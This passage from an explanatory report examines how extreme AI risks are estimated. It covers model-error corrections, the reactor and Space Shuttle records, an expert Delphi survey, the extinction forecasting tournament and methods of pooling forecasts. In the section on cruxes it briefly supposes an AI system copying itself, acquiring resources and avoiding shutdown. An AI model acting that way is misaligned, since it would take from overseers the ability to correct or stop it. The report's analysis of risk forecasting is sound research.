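In the simplest calculation, the expected yearly loss from each kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss. A disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and an average toll of a million deaths adds 100 expected deaths a year. An analyst who relies on past events might notice only 20% of such dangers, and would then miss 80 of those deaths on average. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that speculation gives better estimates.

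That conclusion depends on their assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the underwriters overestimate the frequency tenfold, they will report 1,000 expected deaths instead of 100, a much larger error than missing 80. Carpenter and colleagues consider this danger and hope that separating the writers from the underwriters will help, because the underwriters can then be sceptical of a frightening story. This seems sensible, but underwriters normally learn to price risks from insurance claims, and there are no claims for AI catastrophes. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because it mainly involved estimating losses, not the chance of an attack.

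A detailed scenario helps an underwriter estimate damage, but the detail also makes the scenario less likely. The chance that a particular bomb explodes on a particular corner at a particular minute is practically zero. To get a useful frequency, underwriters would have to price a whole class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American cities, and make sure the classes don't overlap before adding them up. The mathematics also assumes that the average loss is finite, and when losses have a heavy tail, it may be impossible to estimate that average.

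The proposal includes no probabilities for AI disasters, so its value for now is in the stories. A good story may reveal a step that someone could block, however the story is scored. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it may also give an attacker ideas. However many stories people write, the total leaves out events that nobody has imagined.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that nobody should adopt this figure as it stands. It is the probability of disaster if the scientists' argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

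Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The scientists have calculated only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. For illustration, Ord and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the sum is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about 1.001 in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of *model error*. With eight billion people at risk, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

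The result depends heavily on the two added numbers:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If flawed, catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in a billion |

The result of the original calculation stays roughly the same only in the bottom right corner. Elsewhere, making the calculation itself more precise would change almost nothing.

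Ord and colleagues argue that if a calculated risk of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because nearly every other possible value is higher. With a middling estimate, the true risk could easily be lower, but correcting for a possible mistake also matters less. If a calculated risk of 10% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk must be between 9.99% and 10.09%.

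### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. In biomedical journals, about 6 papers in 100,000 are retracted, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be 100 to 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

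A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, so none of these figures is the chance that a given safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the theory, the model built from it, and the calculations separately. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet warm.

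The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. It also depends on what counts as a flaw. Flaws are common but mostly harmless if every misplaced digit counts, and rarer but more dangerous if only errors that overturn the conclusion do. An assessor therefore has to choose the probability of a flaw and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw together. A reasonable starting point for the second is the probability the assessor would have given the catastrophe before reading the argument. This is low if nobody can describe how the disaster would happen, as with a dropped pencil causing a catastrophe, and higher if there is a known mechanism.

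A second argument can greatly reduce the risk from model error. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, model error adds 1 in a billion to the total risk. This calculation requires the arguments to be truly independent, which is hard to achieve when two teams use the same theory.

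Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more of the same. One analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed somewhere.

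The physicists' argument relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and arrived at an even lower limit, one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held despite the flaw, which is some evidence that the second number can be small.

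Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the larger collider at CERN would not be dangerous. Most theories imply that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside ordinary bodies such as the Earth. If they lost their charge too, the dangerous kinds would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument applies if the one before it fails, but still wanted an estimate of the chance that all three fail.

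Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is less likely than a fair coin landing heads 132 times in a row. To accept this figure as the overall probability, we would have to be almost certain that the physics contains no mistakes, and no human argument has justified that much certainty. The collider has since run for years without harm, which is what we would expect whether the true risk was 10^−40 or one in a million.

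Models of AI risk are much less well established than particle physics. Risk B, the pandemic designed with AI, had a calculated chance of 1 in 2,000. If there is a 10% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of the pandemic in that case, the total probability is about 1 in 700. The correction is only threefold because the calculated chance wasn't tiny. Someone who calculated one in a billion for the same pandemic, with the same doubts about the model, would have to report about 1 in 1,000.

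### What happened to the reactors and the Space Shuttle

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the group couldn't say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

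One accident doesn't refute the estimate. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melted core in that time was nearly 20%. Worldwide, the total is roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melted core. The three best-known accidents melted five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If all five were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima, and if it counts as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The study was also of American designs, which were very different from Chernobyl's.

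So the calculation was probably too low by a factor of three to five for the whole world, which is respectable for an event with hardly any history. The study also identified some of the right weak points. It found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators, and at Three Mile Island the reactor lost cooling water through a relief valve stuck open while the operators misread what was happening. But 1 in 20,000 is a fairly large probability, and the engineers had failure records for pumps and valves. The reactor record doesn't show that the method works for probabilities as small as one in a billion, or for systems without such records.

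The NASA managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle was a much worse failure. Before *Challenger*, the Shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss. By the rule of three, that record rules out only loss rates above about 12%, so it was consistent with both the managers' figure and the engineers' 1 in 100. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was about 39% under the engineers' figure and about one in a million under the managers'.

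After the loss of *Challenger*, a small initial doubt about the managers' figure mattered far more than the figure itself. Someone who had been 99.9% sure of that figure, and had given the engineers' figure the remaining 0.1%, should have raised the probability that the engineers' figure was right to about 44% after that one loss in 25 flights.

Price notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to base their judgement on, and argues that AI differs from the Shuttle only in degree. That difference is considerable, because the engineers had inspected boosters from earlier flights and found seals damaged by hot gas. Still, the estimate Feynman got by asking them was off by less than a factor of two.

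## What expert panels say, and how the question changes the answer

The *Challenger* engineers had worked with the boosters they were judging. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, so researchers ask people who study AI or people who have forecast other events well. Their probability estimates range from about one in five to one in 30 million. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from what the researchers asked and how they combined the answers.

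### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed every round.

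Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, covering the period to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", no one takes additional measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations take cost-effective ones. The survey didn't specify these measures, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

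The scale covers ten areas of harm. For physical harm and financial loss, the levels are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
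| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight areas include privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, where "catastrophic" means something like the global collapse of democracy. A risk can reach the top level through any of the ten areas, so the level includes both human extinction and a $100 billion loss that kills nobody. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. After a pilot, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion each year, but this left a $50 billion loss without a level.

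Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average catastrophe probability of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained at that level: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues note that many safety frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable", but they describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

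The panel may include too many people who worry about AI, because they are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them. The team acknowledges this, and cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. It also says that its results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is weak support, because the platform question it cites is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

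### Eighteen risks that overlap

The risk categories overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so would make some AI catastrophe by 2030 seem almost certain: if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities that let them do it, so an AI-designed pathogen belongs in both. "Competitive dynamics", the race between developers, can hardly kill anyone except through another risk on the list.

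If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The survey didn't ask for the overall chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring one. The overlap also rules out adding expected losses across the list, because the total would count many of the same deaths several times.

### What the average severity hides

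The study's list of the most severe risks orders them by mean severity. This is the average of the level numbers from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability of each level. The top five under business as usual are almost level:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 68 |
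| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 71 |

The experts' ratings of dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 points in mean severity, but they judged dangerous capabilities 1.7 times as likely to be catastrophic. The means are close because the experts expected the non-catastrophic outcomes of false information to be somewhat worse. The gap in catastrophe probabilities is uncertain because different groups of experts rated the two risks, and the 95% confidence intervals (16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9–18.1% for false information) overlap slightly.

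Averaging level numbers treats every step between levels as equally large, although the step from minor to substantial may be a single death and the step from severe to catastrophic may be billions. Multiplying row and column numbers on an ordinary risk matrix has the same flaw.

The project's website plots the risks on a chart, with mean severity on the horizontal axis and the combined probability of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm on the vertical axis. Risk E below is the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, which explains the chart. Risk F and the death tolls for each level are invented for comparison.

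| Level | Deaths | Risk E | Risk F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 Minor | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 Substantial | 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 Severe | 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 10 million | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean severity** | | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| **Chance of substantial harm or worse** | | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected deaths** | | About 500,000 | About 2 million |

E and F occupy the same point on the chart, although F is four times as likely to be catastrophic and has four times the expected deaths. The chart is a risk matrix without the grid lines, and its averages hide this difference. The team also publishes the full distribution and the probability of catastrophe for each risk, which are better suited to assessing extreme harm.

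The order changed again when Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts a simpler question, which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity. "Loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. The experts may have cared about harms that the severity scale misses, or been more easily alarmed by risks outside their own fields.

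### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered much larger disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts.

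A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the medians for all causes combined. Experts put catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and extinction at 6%, while superforecasters said 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI:

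| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths from AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 240 million |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 30 million |

These figures are compatible with the 21.5% from the Delphi study because the events are very different. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts from earlier tournaments that put the chance of an AI disaster killing 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. A person could give a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths without contradicting themselves.

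Whether an AI catastrophe counts as improbable therefore depends partly on which catastrophe is meant. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 is low by everyday standards. Spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same as the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate for a core melt in one reactor. But extinction is far worse than a core melt, and no regulator would license a reactor that might kill everyone.

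*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers partly reflected how dangerous they think the world is in general. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every kind of disaster, though this skill doesn't prove that they are right about extinction.

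The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

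### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%, and for extinction caused by AI, it was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, most of them low, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million).

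| Question to the public | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Changing the question format lowers the expected deaths from extinction of any kind from 400 million to about 530. It also moves the estimate for AI from far above Price's 1 in 10 million bound on acceptable risk to below it, without any argument about AI.

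The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and "very unlikely" easily becomes 1% or 2%. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may instead choose a number by comparing the risk with those examples. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the same rare examples in percentages and another group the 1-in-X format with examples that are all fairly common.

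Format also affects how people read probabilities. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a fixed sense of danger would then give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format, which fits the direction of the public's answers. But a modest difference in perception can't explain a 750,000-fold gap. More likely, most respondents had no particular probability in mind until someone asked for one.

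Repeating the survey or asking people how confident they are wouldn't reveal that their answers depend on the wording. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate study of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, and the respondents were fairly confident in their answers.

The follow-up covered only the public. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would lower estimates by a factor of several hundred, reducing the experts' 3% to less than 1 in 10,000.

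Asking for percentages could have inflated the Delphi figures too. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance had to enter 0.01 in one of five boxes that had to add up to 100. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20% each. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, for which the severity scale had no category. Experts said it was hard to rate, yet it too received at least 5% for catastrophe with mitigations in place. Some of the 5% in other rows may also come from experts guessing when they had little idea of the probability.

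For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends frequencies, since percentages would need decimals. It also warns against comparing frequencies with different denominators and suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. Panel organisers could similarly ask for both a percentage and odds, then show each person any conflict between the two. Someone who answered both 2% and 1 in 30 million would have to decide which they meant. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced forthcoming work on methods for low-probability forecasts.

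### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

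| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. They would do so by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advances in language models lie behind all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It still counts against trusting the superforecasters' low risk figure on the strength of their record, at least where that figure assumes slow progress.

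Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists were too optimistic about clean energy. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than the public but did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change. This rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also put the probability of extinction at zero, and that forecast would score perfectly whenever it was checked, because no one could check it after an extinction.

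The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far the results can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. The next large batch of questions won't resolve until 2030.

### Twenty-two people look for the source of their disagreement

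The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller project, led by Josh Rosenberg. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a method known as *adversarial collaboration*. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

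Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts, or one percentage point out of 20.

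The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would eventually cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So most of the sceptics saw some danger in AI but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe within 80 years. The disagreement a survey recorded would have depended on the period it asked about, ranging from a 160-fold difference for 2100 to near agreement for the next millennium.

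### Ten answers and three averages

Whoever reports a panel's result usually reduces the experts' estimates to one number. For rare events, the method used to do this can affect the result more than the experts do. If nine experts put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and one puts it at 10%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%.

| Method | Result | Expected deaths | Result if the tenth expert says 90% |
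|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 81 million | 9% |
| Median | 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.02% | 1.6 million | 0.03% |

To get the *geometric mean of odds*, the assessor converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. This works like an ordinary average on a scale where each step multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

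One expert's answer of 10% accounts for 99% of the mean. That is correct if each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 10% by itself gives an expected risk of 1%. The mean is a poor choice if that expert misread the question or typed 10 instead of 0.10. The median is safe against such mistakes, but it would be the same if the tenth expert had said 90%, so it also leaves out anything that expert knows and the others don't.

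The geometric mean of odds, which seems like a sensible compromise, is sensitive to very low answers. If one of the nine changes their answer from 0.01% to one in a trillion, the mean and median hardly move, but the geometric mean falls from 0.02% to about 0.003%. If one of them answers zero, it falls to zero whatever the others say. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found answers of exactly zero in each of the four categories of risk it examined, mostly from superforecasters, and had to leave them out to get a usable figure.

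Different panels' headline figures are often calculated differently. The Delphi study reports means and the tournament reports medians, so a few very high estimates would raise the Delphi figure but hardly change the tournament's. In the tournament's accuracy check, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But the check covered only 38 questions, few of which could show whether a forecast of 0.01% should have been 1%.

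Confidence intervals don't solve this problem either. The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9–26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. It would shrink to almost nothing with enough experts, even if they were all guessing.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but there is no such theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to defer to it. They argue that a state that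 restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to rare events. The usual scoring method, the *Brier score*, helps explain why. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions about events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and says 1% every time. Most likely none of the events happens, and the total penalty is 0.1. A single forecast of 50% on a coin toss adds a penalty of 0.25. So someone could overestimate every rare risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

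Other scoring methods penalise this error more heavily. By the rule of three, about 300 such questions without a single event would cast doubt on the 1% forecast. Testing a forecast of 1 in 10,000 the same way would take about 30,000 questions, none of them about AI extinction.

Some leading forecasters concede much of this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. They wrote this before the tournament began, and its results support their view, as does the public's answer of 1 in 15 million.

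The forecasters' main reply is that governments can't avoid judging the probability. A minister who ignores a risk has treated it as small, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Written figures at least let other people compare the judgement with their own and look for the cause of any difference, as the 22 participants did in 2023. Without numbers, two officials can agree that extinction is "unlikely" when one means 5% and the other means one in a billion.

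Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks. The Delphi study and the tournament both give this some support. But unreliable estimates can also be too low, and both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, but it makes the low estimates harder to defend if they assumed that dangerous systems were far away.

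The two sides disagree less about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are helpful across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Forecasts can help identify such policies even if nobody trusts them to one significant figure. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of extinction by AI. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the measure is worth its cost if it saves at least 1,000 lives in expectation, which it does if the risk is above 1 in 4 million. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both far above that, so their disagreement doesn't change the decision. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is below it, so on that estimate the measure would not be worth its cost.

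Supporters of the measure would thus only have to show that the risk is at least 1 in 4 million, which is much easier than showing that it is 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask how anyone knows that the measure would halve the risk. Supporters couldn't answer by citing the Delphi study, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work.

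## Ways to report confidence in an extreme-risk estimate

A statement of confidence can affect a decision that can be postponed or revisited, as most decisions about AI can. For a single choice that nobody can postpone or revisit, anyone who weighs the cost of a measure against expected deaths needs only one probability, the average over everything the assessor considers possible. Two assessors who both say 1% will then recommend the same choice, even if one has studied the system for years and the other is guessing.

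### Two estimates of 1% a year

Suppose two teams assess the same AI system. One team is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that the system can't cause one and a 10% chance that the risk is 10% a year. That team's average is 0.1 × 10%, so it also reports 1% for the first year.

| | Firm estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | 1% | 1% |
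| Chance over ten years | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Chance over a hundred years | 63% | 10% |
| Yearly risk after ten years without a catastrophe | 1% | 0.4% |
| Yearly risk after one catastrophe that people survive | 1% | 10% |

A firm estimate of a 1% annual risk gives a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A split estimate, with a 10% chance that the annual risk is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero, gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. The split figure is lower because the danger, if it exists, threatens the same system every year, so the risk is concentrated in the 10% of cases where the danger is real. Ten years without a catastrophe should reassure the team with the split estimate, because they are evidence that the danger doesn't exist, but not the team with the firm estimate.

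Research also has a different value for each team. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that rules it out for a year costs $20 billion. At 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, so neither team would buy the safeguard. Under the split estimate, a test that showed whether the system is dangerous would have a 10% chance of revealing an expected loss of $100 billion. The team would then buy the safeguard for an expected net gain of $80 billion, so the test is worth up to $8 billion in the first year alone, compared with nothing under the firm estimate.

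As a defender of expected value could point out, ordinary probabilities produced all of these results without a separate rating of confidence. If every assessor could say how likely each possible rate was, nobody would need another scale. The formats below differ mainly in what they offer assessors who can't do this.

### Ranges and full distributions

An assessor might report the probability of Risk B, the pandemic that is designed with AI and kills a billion people within five years, like this: "The probability is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 200 (90% range), with a median of 1 in 6,300 and a mean of 1 in 700."

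The mean is nine times the median because the range is so wide. Both figures assume that the assessor's beliefs form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplied by the death toll, the median gives about 160,000 expected deaths and the mean gives 1.4 million. An assessor who writes "central estimate: 1 in 6,300" without saying that it is the median may therefore mislead readers who use it to calculate expected deaths. About two thirds of the mean comes from the 5% of the curve above 1 in 200, so the 90% range leaves out most of the expected loss.

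The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) similarly recommends a full distribution or a numerical range over words wherever there is enough information for one. It advises quantifying the tails as far as possible, because unlikely outcomes can matter greatly when they are large or irreversible. It also notes that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding how a system works. This tendency would make most ranges for AI too narrow.

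A range for a probability is harder to interpret than a range for a temperature. If a forecaster gives an 80% range for the next day's temperature every day, about 80% of the ranges should contain the measured temperature. Nobody can measure the true probability of the pandemic, so a range for it can't be checked this way. One workable approach is to define the range as where the assessor expects the estimate to end up after a specified piece of research, which can be checked once the research is done.

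Readers often want a single number, and it needn't be the average. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how the International Whaling Commission set quotas for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. Statisticians calculated a distribution for the number of whales the hunters could take without shrinking the population. The Commission treated the 5th percentile as a ceiling and set the quota slightly below it. Over the next ten years, the whale population grew and the hunt continued. Politicians and officials had only one figure to discuss, and they didn't have to agree on how to weigh whales against a community's culture.

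A regulator could treat the 95th percentile of B's probability, 1 in 200, the same way. But the whale distribution came from a model of births, deaths and catches, while the top of B's range is a judgement that an assessor could easily move by a factor of three. Choosing the 95th percentile over the 80th is also a decision about how much caution to apply, and the regulator should make it before seeing the result.

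### Sets of probabilities without weights

Some assessors can name a range but have no basis for saying that one part of it is more likely than another. They can report a *set of probabilities*, sometimes called an imprecise probability: "The evidence is compatible with any probability from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200, and we have no grounds for preferring one." Unlike the range above, this set has no median or mean, so B's expected deaths can only be bounded between 5,000 and 5 million. Risk D's 20,000 expected deaths fall within those bounds, so the order of B and D remains unknown.

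The assessor should state the rule for including a probability in the set. The set might contain one probability for each credible model, or one for each expert on a panel. Without such a rule, a cautious assessor can always widen the set until nobody can disagree with it.

Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever happens. If an assessor's set of probabilities includes zero, its lower end won't move even after an incident in which an AI system nearly causes a pandemic. An assessor who only means "very small" should therefore choose a small positive number as the lower end and justify it.

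### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both write for readers who want estimates in words, and they distinguish the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement.

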